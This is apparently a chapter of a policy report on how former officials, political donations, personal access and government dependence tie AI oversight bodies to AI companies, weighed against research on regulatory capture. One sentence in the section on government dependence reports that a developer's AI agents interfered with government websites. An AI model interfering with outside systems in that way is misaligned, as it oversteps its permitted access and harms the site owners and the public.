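Officials from both parties' administrations have moved to AI companies. The most systematic count covers Joe Biden's administration. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, had identified 98 former senior staff at AI companies, investors, lobbying groups and consultancies by 3 August 2026. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir.

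Many of these people work on the subjects they handled in government. Katrina Mulligan, a former defence official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, runs Anthropic's work for federal civilian agencies.

The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against such moves, searched for people who had made them, so its figures can't show what share of Biden's senior staff went into AI. It acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay, but argues that they could have found jobs elsewhere.

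Companies have hired from the Trump side too. The Next Web (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, was to join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a team on frontier risks, jobs and the relationship between AI companies and governments. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a White House official in Trump's first term, to its board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, the company described his judgement and experience as exactly what it wanted on the board. Anthropic has also hired lobbying firms with links to each party.

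A company that hires a former official may want expertise, political contacts or both, and the appointment alone rarely shows which. Reuters' *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* describes a mixed case. Cuéllar, a former judge and aide to President Barack Obama, co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a California law on AI developers that Anthropic endorsed. In January 2026 he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic's public-benefit mission, and later that year he became its chief global affairs officer, managing relations with governments. Anthropic said it had chosen a consensus builder with wide government experience. Nothing in this sequence suggests that he had a job in mind when he co-led the study, but the possibility cannot be ruled out.

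Paul Christiano's move is the most relevant to voluntary oversight. He had led the US government's safety testing of AI models, and on 9 September 2026 OpenAI recruited him as a director of its nonprofit foundation, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). He had worked on safety at OpenAI before his government job, so he moved from a developer to its overseer and back. However, a seat on a foundation's board is not a lobbying job, and his expertise would be useful in all three places.

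People who moved from the AI industry into government have come largely from investment firms. Scott Kupor, one of the three vice chairs of the Super Intelligence Force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has backed OpenAI and xAI. According to Common Dreams, a former engineering fellow at the firm served as acting chief AI officer at the Department of Health and Human Services. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI policy, was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, had been chief of staff at Thiel Capital, Peter Thiel's investment firm.

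Kratsios co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) with David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026. Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) counts 12 of the council's 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. They include Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and Larry Ellison, chairman of Oracle. The council only advises, and the White House says its general approach is to work with industry to balance innovation and security. Even so, the council could have included people with industry experience and still had more than one member from outside the industry.

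The officials behind the 2023 commitments also had ties, though more distant ones. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Georgetown University kept paying Ben Buchanan while he worked in the Biden administration, where he later helped write the commitments, and that the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan came from a Georgetown research centre that received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. Buchanan's link to Anthropic therefore runs through an investor, a foundation and a university, and since the government covered his salary, it is hard to see what he owed the company.

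### Political money

The AI industry's political money goes mainly to super PACs, committees that may raise unlimited sums as long as they spend them independently of candidates. MAGA Inc. is the one closest to the president. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI a year later, gave it $25 million in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports that the committee raised $102 million in the second half of that year, so his gift was nearly a quarter of the total. NOTUS found in the committee's report to the Federal Election Commission that Elon Musk, another signatory, had given $5 million on 27 June 2025.

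Three months after Brockman's gift, Trump issued an executive order that seeks to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. According to News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, OpenAI executives had argued that a patchwork of state rules would impede innovation. The timing is equally consistent with a donor buying a policy and a donor supporting a president because they already agree. Trump had favoured light regulation since his first days back in office, well before the donation.

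Other AI money goes to candidates for Congress, through two networks that disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, favours light federal regulation and opposes differing state rules. It raised $50.3 million in 2025. NOTUS reported from its filing that nearly all of this came in four gifts of $12.5 million each, from Brockman, his wife, Andreessen and Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz. Andreessen and Horowitz had given another $25 million by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, back the other network, Public First, which supports stricter rules.

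NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million in the 2026 midterm elections, by the group's own figures, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Federal filings up to 20 October show lower sums. CNBC's tally, cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, is about $34 million for the Leading the Future network and $39 million for the groups that favour safeguards, but it covers only independent spending on federal candidates.

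A group's success rate in elections is a poor measure of its influence. Voters elected 41 of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided, but many of them had safe seats. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First backed won. In the most expensive contest, Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in the state by four percentage points. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million opposing him.

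Political money from AI companies therefore doesn't always go toward weakening rules. Money spent in support of stricter rules still creates a tie, since a member of Congress elected with Anthropic's help may hesitate to investigate Anthropic. These networks are less directly connected to the accord than MAGA Inc. is, because Congress doesn't run the accord. Congress will, however, decide whether to turn the accord's terms into law.

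The full amount of the AI industry's political donations is uncertain. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups ahead of the midterms. Some of those groups are "dark money" organisations that don't disclose their donors, so election filings alone would miss part of the total. Donors can also change their minds. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of a further $25 million gift to Leading the Future's network in September 2026, the month he signed the accord.

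### Personal access

Companies pay lobbyists for some of their access to officials, and the law requires them to report the cost. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $2.9 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI spent $1 million, and Anthropic spent $1.6 million, more than four times as much as it had a year earlier.

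The leaders of the largest companies have little need for lobbyists to reach the president. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang met Trump or appeared with him at least 15 times after Trump returned to office. In May 2026, Trump telephoned Huang, who was not on the list of executives for a summit in Beijing, and asked him to join Air Force One in Alaska. International Business Times UK quotes Huang as confirming that "President Trump asked me to come." During the summit, news came out that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

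Such contact may concern oversight itself. According to the Revolving Door Project, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump in May 2026 to drop an executive order to regulate frontier models, and he later issued a version with softer requirements. If this account is right, two future signatories of the accord helped weaken the government's previous attempt at oversight. But private conversations leave few records, and the group relaying the report is openly hostile to all three men.

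In August 2026 the major AI companies met the government to clear up confusion over its unpublished rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy.

Officials say they need to meet with industry to do their jobs. When ProPublica asked about Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's meetings with technology companies, his department said that its mission "requires engagement with industry leaders, stakeholders, and international partners". That justifies meetings in general, but it doesn't explain why some companies get them and others don't.

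Access can also come through family. In September 2026, OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, to oversee its policy work in the north-eastern states, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). She has her own qualifications, having been chief of staff of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers before working for Amazon. Her new job concerns state policy, not the Senate.

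### The government's own dependence

Even if no one in an administration were a shareholder, donor or former investor, it would have reasons to go easy on AI companies. For example, the Defense Department is already a customer. At a San Francisco investment event covered by the Associated Press (AP) in October 2026, an analyst said $13.5 billion of US defence spending was meant for autonomous systems and AI.

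The government also earns money from the industry. Under the January 2026 framework, Nvidia pays the government 25% of its revenue from chip sales to China. This gives the Treasury a financial interest in sales that the Commerce Department is supposed to control on security grounds.

Much larger sums depend indirectly on the companies. Alphabet alone planned to spend at least $195 billion on data centres and AI-related technology in 2026. The Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 3% on the day of Huang's return, and Trump told The Wall Street Journal that the market's response showed "the decision was right". According to AP, Trump has staked his political capital on the industry's success. He has warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose", meaning AI and data centres.

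The administration sees AI as a race with China and has compared building AI infrastructure to the Manhattan Project. An official who shares this view may sincerely believe that delaying an American model endangers the country.

These interests are not private, since promoting growth and national security is part of a government's job, so they don't create a conflict of interest in the usual sense. But the same officials are also supposed to notice when the companies' products are unsafe. Governments depend on banks and aircraft makers too and still regulate them, so dependence doesn't rule out firm oversight. Dependence can even be a reason for firm oversight. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI agents had interfered with government websites, the White House said that telling the government and repairing the damage were "not optional".

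### British cases

Similar career ties exist in Britain, where the AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister whose government founded the institute in 2023, became a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs saw a risk that he would appear to give the companies unfair access and influence. It advised him not to lobby the government for them until July 2026, two years after he left office. Sunak said he would not advise the companies on British policy and would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

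George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer from 2010 to 2016, agreed in December 2025 to run OpenAI's programme of partnerships with national governments. He had been out of office for nine years, so he had no recent inside knowledge, but his contacts were presumably part of his appeal.

The institute has recruited from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI's governance team and in 2025 also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Both changed employers rather than joining on secondment, in which a developer lends the institute an employee who will later return. A secondment would be a stronger tie, because the employee's next job would depend on the company under test.

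The British government also depends on the companies. It signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 that cover, among other things, the use of AI in public services, and it presents such agreements as a source of growth. It therefore hopes for investment and better services from the same developers whose models its institute tests for dangers.

### Which ties the public can see and the government can remove

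The five kinds of tie need different remedies. A tie is visible if an outsider can find out about it, measurable if a figure gives a fair idea of its strength, and removable if the government could end it without giving up something it needs. The ratings below are rough judgements on the US cases.

| Tie | Visible | Measurable | Removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholdings | High for listed companies; lower for stakes held through private funds | Medium: officials report wide ranges, sometimes late | High: the official can sell |
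| Careers | High for past jobs; very low for jobs that an official hopes to get | Low: a count of moves does not show loyalty or influence | Low for past jobs; medium for future ones, which rules can delay |
| Political money | High for super PACs; low for groups that hide their donors | High for disclosed gifts, though not for their effect | Low: a politician can refuse new gifts but cannot undo the help already received |
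| Personal access | Low: lobbying costs are public, but most private calls and dinners are not | Low: the number of meetings says little about what happened in them | Medium: officials can record meetings and open them to more companies |
| Government dependence | High in outline; low for classified work | Medium: contracts have a price, but a strategic advantage does not | Very low: the government would have to change its suppliers or its economic and security policy |

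## How close ties can change an overseer's decisions

An official can own shares in a company, or hope to work for it, and still make the same decisions about it as an official with no such tie. Critics who claim that a tie damaged oversight therefore have to show that it changed what the official did. People allege the worst form of this damage, usually called regulatory capture, far more often than they prove it.

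### What it takes to show capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a deliberately strict test. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured its overseer should:

1. say what the public interest requires in the matter, precisely enough that others could show the account to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted with the aim of bringing about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

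Their definition also requires the shift to be consistent or repeated, so one bad decision isn't capture. Showing that the industry gained isn't enough either. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Motive is also weak evidence, because every company has a reason to want a friendlier overseer.

Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter to a railway president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, even though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would favour the railways more as it aged. The letter shows only that a lawyer with a stake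 in the outcome predicted the railways would capture the commission, though scholars have often cited it as evidence that they did.

Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. In the older literature, established companies obtain rules that keep competitors out. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, companies weaken the rules or their enforcement. Some critics of the accord say it protects established companies from competitors, while others say it is too weak to constrain those companies. A weak agreement does little to keep competitors out, at least until Congress turns it into law, so each claim needs its own evidence.

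Capture can also be weak, so that the public still benefits from oversight but less than it should, or strong enough that the public would be better off with no oversight or a completely new system. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common, and they object to writers who treat any sign of capture as a reason to abolish the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI partly because of the risk of capture, which it notes can occur without corruption. But AI companies would have the same reasons to influence a private or voluntary overseer.

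The obvious standard for judging whether a government agency serves the public interest is the law it enforces. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests comparing policy with the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. The accord has no such statute, so anyone who suspects that officials went easy on its signatories must first define what firm oversight would have required, and the accord's text gives little guidance. Capture is therefore harder to prove under a voluntary agreement than under a law, even if it is just as common.

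Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases. The test suits a scholar diagnosing a particular agency, but a government deciding whether officials may own shares in the companies they oversee can reasonably act on less evidence. Courts similarly keep judges off their relatives' cases without first proving that such judges are unfair.

### Exchange of favours

The simplest way for a tie to change a decision is a trade. A company gives a politician something of value, such as a campaign donation. The politician knows what the company wants, decides accordingly, and can expect further support. Nobody has to state the terms, so the trade leaves little evidence. A threat can work the same way, for example if a company signals that it will fund an official's opponents.

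*All the President's Friends*, a paper by the finance scholars Brown and Huang, looks for signs of such benefits using White House visitor logs from Barack Obama's presidency. It identifies 2,401 meetings between federal officials and top executives of companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 2009 to 2015. Companies were more likely to get access if they had given more to Obama's campaigns, were larger, spent more on lobbying or had more government contracts.

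Brown and Huang then measured the companies' abnormal returns, meaning the gain or loss in share price beyond what one would normally expect. From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, these returns averaged 0.38%, or $380 million for a company worth $100 billion. The average was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Obama than to his opponent and 0.27% for the rest.

Executives partly choose when to visit, so good news at a company could explain both the meeting and the rise in its shares. Donald Trump's election in 2016 offers a better test, because no company chose its timing. In the three days after the result, shares in companies with access to Obama's White House lagged behind those of similar companies by about 0.70%, even after Brown and Huang adjusted for donations, lobbying and government contracts. They also found that, after the meetings, companies with access won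 more government contracts than similar companies without it and, on less certain evidence, received more favourable regulatory decisions.

The regulatory finding matters most here because it concerns what officials did, whereas share prices reflect only what investors expected. But it doesn't prove capture, since an executive may have improved a decision by pointing out a real mistake in a rule. Companies with access to Obama may also have depended on his policies in ways that the adjustments missed. The study is good evidence that access is valuable, but it can't show how much of that value came at the public's expense.

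### The hope of a future job

An official who hopes to work in the industry can be influenced before any company offers her a job. She knows which companies hire people like her and expects them to remember how she treated them, so in close cases she gives them the benefit of the doubt.

The best evidence that close ties can change an overseer's decisions comes from US patent examiners, who decide whether to grant patents and often leave for the law firms that file the applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over one million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who handled them, and the examiners to their later employers. Within each technical field, the patent office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners couldn't favour a firm just by picking its easiest cases.

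Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The 8.5-point estimate comes from the most demanding comparison, which accounts for differences in examiners' generosity and in the quality of firms' applications. Its margin of error is wide, from roughly 3 to 14 points.

An examiner might also admire a firm's work, and for that reason both approve its applications and later join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann checked for this in several ways:

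- They looked at other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer, where the examiner might also have hoped to find work. Those firms received 6.2% to 11% more patents.
- They compared good and bad years for jobs. The favouritism was strongest when firms were hiring many examiners.
- They looked at firms near the examiner's old university. Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to these firms, but examiners who stayed at the patent office were not.

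The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners had granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

Tabakovic and Wollmann's study is strong evidence that job prospects can bias decisions, although it is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Bias was also easy in this setting, since junior examiners had wide discretion and supervisors mostly approved their decisions without a close look. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't allege explicit deals. They also don't recommend that the government restrict examiners' later jobs, since a ban could put off talented applicants and the prospect of a good job may make examiners work harder.

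Other studies found the opposite effect. Ed deHaan and co-authors, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had pursued their cases more aggressively than their colleagues had. Presumably, this was the best way to show future employers their skills. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the result does not cover how lawyers treated defendants represented by the same firms that later hired them.

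David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), used a large collection of public CVs to follow US bank regulators' careers. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks were rewarding leniency. The three economists suggest that regulators gain knowledge of complicated rules, which banks will pay for. But a regulator with such prospects may prefer rules that are more complicated than the public needs.

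The same person can also be both biased and skilled. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research by Elisabeth Kempf on credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Analysts who later joined a company they had rated had rated it slightly generously, but they were more accurate overall.

The effect of job prospects therefore seems to depend on what the future employer wants from the official. A law firm that hires an SEC lawyer gains from her skill in fighting cases, including cases against companies that were never its clients. A firm that files patent applications gains directly when an examiner is lenient towards them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise reports that research findings differ between agencies.

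The prospect of a job at an AI company may affect overseers differently depending on their work. A government tester who finds a dangerous flaw in a company's model demonstrates the skill that frontier developers hire for, so ambition may make her more thorough. A senior official who decides whether to publish the flaw has less to gain from embarrassing a possible employer. If this is right, a count of moves from government to AI companies includes both cases where the prospect of a job helped oversight and cases where it harmed it.

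### Shared outlook, status and acquaintance

Officials can also favour an industry without wanting anything from it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" in his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He writes that it can happen when officials identify with people in the industry as members of the same group, defer to people with higher social or intellectual standing, or hear mostly from people they know. An honest official can be influenced in this way without noticing.

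Cultural capture is very hard to prove because the industry's view may be right. Carpenter and Moss therefore apply their usual test, under which a shift in opinion that benefits companies counts as capture only if the companies intended and caused it.

*The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Kwak and colleagues, 2013) separated acquaintance from a shared outlook. It examined how the shares of US financial companies moved when news leaked on 21 November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, that Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner as Treasury secretary. Geithner was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The study used three measures of connection: whether a company's executives had met Geithner in 2007 or 2008, whether they had belonged to the same non-profit boards or groups as him, and, more crudely, whether the company was in New York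 City.

Financial companies connected to Timothy Geithner gained about 6% relative to other financial companies after the first full day of trading following news of his nomination as Treasury secretary, and about 12% after ten trading days. When tax problems threatened his confirmation in January 2009, connected companies lost value, but this effect was smaller and less precisely estimated. The results were similar in comparisons of companies with similar size, profitability and debt.

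Acemoglu and colleagues think investors expected Geithner to turn to people he knew and trusted, because he had to make big decisions fast and with little oversight. They don't believe that investors expected corruption, because Geithner had a reputation for honesty and could already have taken a lucrative private job if he had wanted one. Sympathy for Wall Street can't explain the result either, since it should have raised the share prices of similar companies whether or not their executives knew him.

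Share prices reflect what investors expected of Geithner, and investors can be wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues also discuss a study that found ties to Vice President Dick Cheney had no measurable value to companies, and that credited American institutions with keeping such ties in check. The contrast between the two findings is more useful than the 12% figure, because it suggests that connections may matter most when officials have wide discretion and few procedures to follow. Voluntary AI oversight has both features by design, and officials often describe its subject as urgent. This argument is an analogy, though, and nobody has tested it.

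Research on lobbyists also suggests that knowing officials personally is valuable in itself. In an article for VoxEU, Acemoglu and colleagues cite a finding that lobbyists switch to different issues when their friends in Congress move to different committees. Another study found that lobbyists lose a large part of their income when a senator they know leaves office. Neither should happen if clients are paying mainly for expertise.

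### Dependence on the industry for information

When AI companies hold most of the knowledge an overseer needs, they can shape its decisions by choosing what to disclose, when, and in what terms. The official then draws a reasonable conclusion from one-sided facts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes this argument about technology regulation, where policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant companies that have expertise but also a stake in the outcome.

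Dependence differs from the other mechanisms because an official with no shares, job prospects or friends in the industry can be just as dependent. It also makes failures hard to interpret, because a regulator without close ties but with too few engineers might have made the same mistakes that critics tend to blame on cosy relations after an accident. Two well-documented failures, one in nuclear power and one in aviation, show how far the evidence can separate these explanations.

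#### Japan's nuclear regulators before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant and knocked out its power supply, causing three reactors to melt down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

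Much of the commission's evidence concerns close ties between regulators and the nuclear industry. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Whenever regulators planned a new rule, they asked the operators about their intentions. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, told operators that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the justification for that decision. TEPCO resisted new rules through the industry's federation because the rules could interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

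But the commission also found that the regulators lacked the expertise to ensure safety. It considered this one reason they had become the operators' captives, letting the operators postpone measures or take them voluntarily.

Since 2006, NISA and TEPCO had both known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, yet it gave no specific instructions. More engineers would have told NISA little that it didn't already know. One explanation for the lack of instructions is NISA's closeness to TEPCO, and another is the regulators' own commitment to the idea that nuclear plants were safe.

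Lobbying can't explain everything either. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site to fire or explosion. NISA learned of these measures but didn't tell TEPCO about them, so TEPCO is unlikely to have lobbied against them. The commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

The case still nearly passes Carpenter and Moss's test. Protecting the public from a meltdown is a clear standard, the regulators delayed repeatedly, and the commission documented the industry's resistance. The hardest thing to show is how much of the delay the industry caused. The regulators' lack of expertise probably made the industry's arguments more effective, since officials who can't check a claim have little basis for opposing it.

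#### The US aviation regulator and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to carry out safety checks on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff to do them all. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had a little over 40 people. Boeing paid these employees and, under the system in use since 2009, selected them.

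Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. A 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transport committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA.

The FAA failed over MCAS largely because it lacked information. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, which pilots' manuals omitted as a result. An official with no ties to Boeing could have fallen for the same deception. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. With more specialists, the agency might have discovered for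 itself how the software worked.

The best evidence of closeness is a decision about the 737 MAX's rudder cables. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the cables in case an engine broke apart, but their managers accepted Boeing's case against a redesign. The FAA had the knowledge and staff to see the problem, so a shortage of either can't explain the decision. However, managers may overrule specialists for good reasons, and the cables played no part in the crashes. The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf also had conflicts of interest. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded reported undue pressure.

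More staff would therefore probably have helped with MCAS, but not with the rudder cables. It is harder to tell whether delegation itself was a case of capture, because manufacturers wanted more of it but Congress had also repeatedly encouraged it. Carpenter and Moss are less inclined to call it capture when elected lawmakers approve looser rules than when an agency loosens them alone.

### Evidence on AI policy

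In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked which of these mechanisms operate in AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mainly with American experts from government, universities and civil society. They asked what goals AI regulation should serve, showed the experts a table of possible routes of influence, and asked which mattered most. These were the most common answers:

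| Route of influence | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials, for example in private meetings or over dinner | 13 |
| Academic capture | Company money and computing power shape the research that officials use | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
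| Status | Officials defer to executives' technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies shape the press coverage that influences officials | 7 |

Most of these experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. Most feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One interviewee, a think tank executive, said that voluntary promises such as the 2023 White House commitments essentially set the agenda for later regulation. Another, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want laws that match their existing practices, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. Critics have since made the same argument about the accord.

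The study has clear limits as evidence about the present. It took place before the accord and before Trump's second term. It records what experts believed, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some of their answers. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time, so the companies' own view is missing. The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered then, though some expected it to matter more once regulation arrived.

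*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the AI industry's methods of influencing regulation into 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common involved shaping public debate and avoiding or disputing existing law. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest is at stake.

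Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but their figures can't establish that, and they acknowledge that the study doesn't try to measure how much capture occurs. Their counts depend on what journalists choose to report and how researchers label it. Some of the study's categories are also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. For instance, a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced the officials who enforce it. The study is more useful as a list of what to look for.

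The Revolving Door Project's account of how Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks talked Trump out of a stricter order on frontier models comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. If the account is accurate, the industry acted and policy moved in its favour. But the test also requires a repeated pattern, and this is a single episode. It would also have to be shown that the stricter draft served the public better, which is open to dispute, and Trump might have softened the order without the three men's intervention.

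Nobody has yet shown that a tie changed an official's decision under the accord or the 2023 commitments, or that government testers were more lenient with AI companies that later hired them. The lack of proof is only slightly reassuring, because such effects would be very hard to detect. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare a million recorded decisions, assigned almost at random, but the accord covers six companies, the officials involved make few decisions, and most of the evidence is confidential. Even a rough check would require records of who met whom, earlier drafts of the December timetable, and the test results that officials chose not to publish.

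## What oversight gains from close contact

Officials could avoid many of these risks by limiting their contact with AI companies, but they would know much less about what they oversee. A developer knows how it trained a model, how the model behaved in internal tests and which weaknesses its engineers have not yet fixed. An outsider with an ordinary account can test only the finished product, with its safeguards switched on.

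Developers can also change a model within weeks, while an agency usually needs months or years to write a rule. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) quotes a warning that a factory inspector who enforces every written rule may antagonise the company and miss a more serious danger that the rules don't cover. An official who talks regularly to a developer's engineers can ask about a new danger before anyone has written a rule on it.

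Companies probably disclose more to officials they trust. Scholz argues that companies are more likely to report a newly discovered problem if they expect the agency to help solve it, rather than write a simple rule and enforce it strictly. This matters most for problems only the company can see, such as a near miss in an internal test.

Few people can test a frontier model competently, and many of them, including the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, have worked at leading AI companies. An agency that refused to hire such people could end up without the expertise to ensure safety, as Japan's nuclear regulators did.

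Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, argues for candid dialogue between the government and AI laboratories mainly on the grounds of speed and disclosure. In a CNBC interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compared AI with aviation, saying the government had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time".

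Aviation is an awkward precedent for close contact. In 1996, after a crash that killed 110 people, Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote the industry because critics thought it conflicted with safety. Congress had voted to split the Atomic Energy Commission for a similar reason in 1974. These cases are reasons to avoid having one agency both promote an industry and oversee its safety, but they are not reasons to avoid dialogue. Scott Kupor, one of Clayton's vice chairs, has also said that the government should be able to verify what companies tell it, according to MeriTalk.

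### The regulation game

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, use a simple game to explain when a company and its regulator can cooperate. They took it from Scholz, who had devised it for pollution control. The company chooses whether to comply with the purpose of a rule or evade it, and the regulator chooses between flexible and strict enforcement. Each cell of the table gives the yearly cut in pollution, followed by the yearly cost to the company:

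| | Flexible enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Scholz loosely based two of the cells on cases he had investigated in California. In one case, a company and its regulator agreed on a change in production that cut emissions more, and at a lower cost, than the legally required equipment would have (100 tons; $2 million). In the other, the two sides fought for years over a similar rule, and the company finally installed the smallest legal device and ran it as little as it could (75 tons; $3 million). The other two cells are hypothetical.

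Both sides prefer the first outcome to the second, but in a single encounter they will probably end up with the second. Whatever the other side does, the company saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by enforcing strictly.

Repeated dealing can change this. Suppose the regulator plays "tit for tat": it starts out flexible and then copies the company's last move. A company that evades once saves $1 million this year. If it goes back to complying next year, while the regulator is being strict, it pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Evading is worthwhile only if the company values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today, for instance because it doubts it will deal with the same regulator again.

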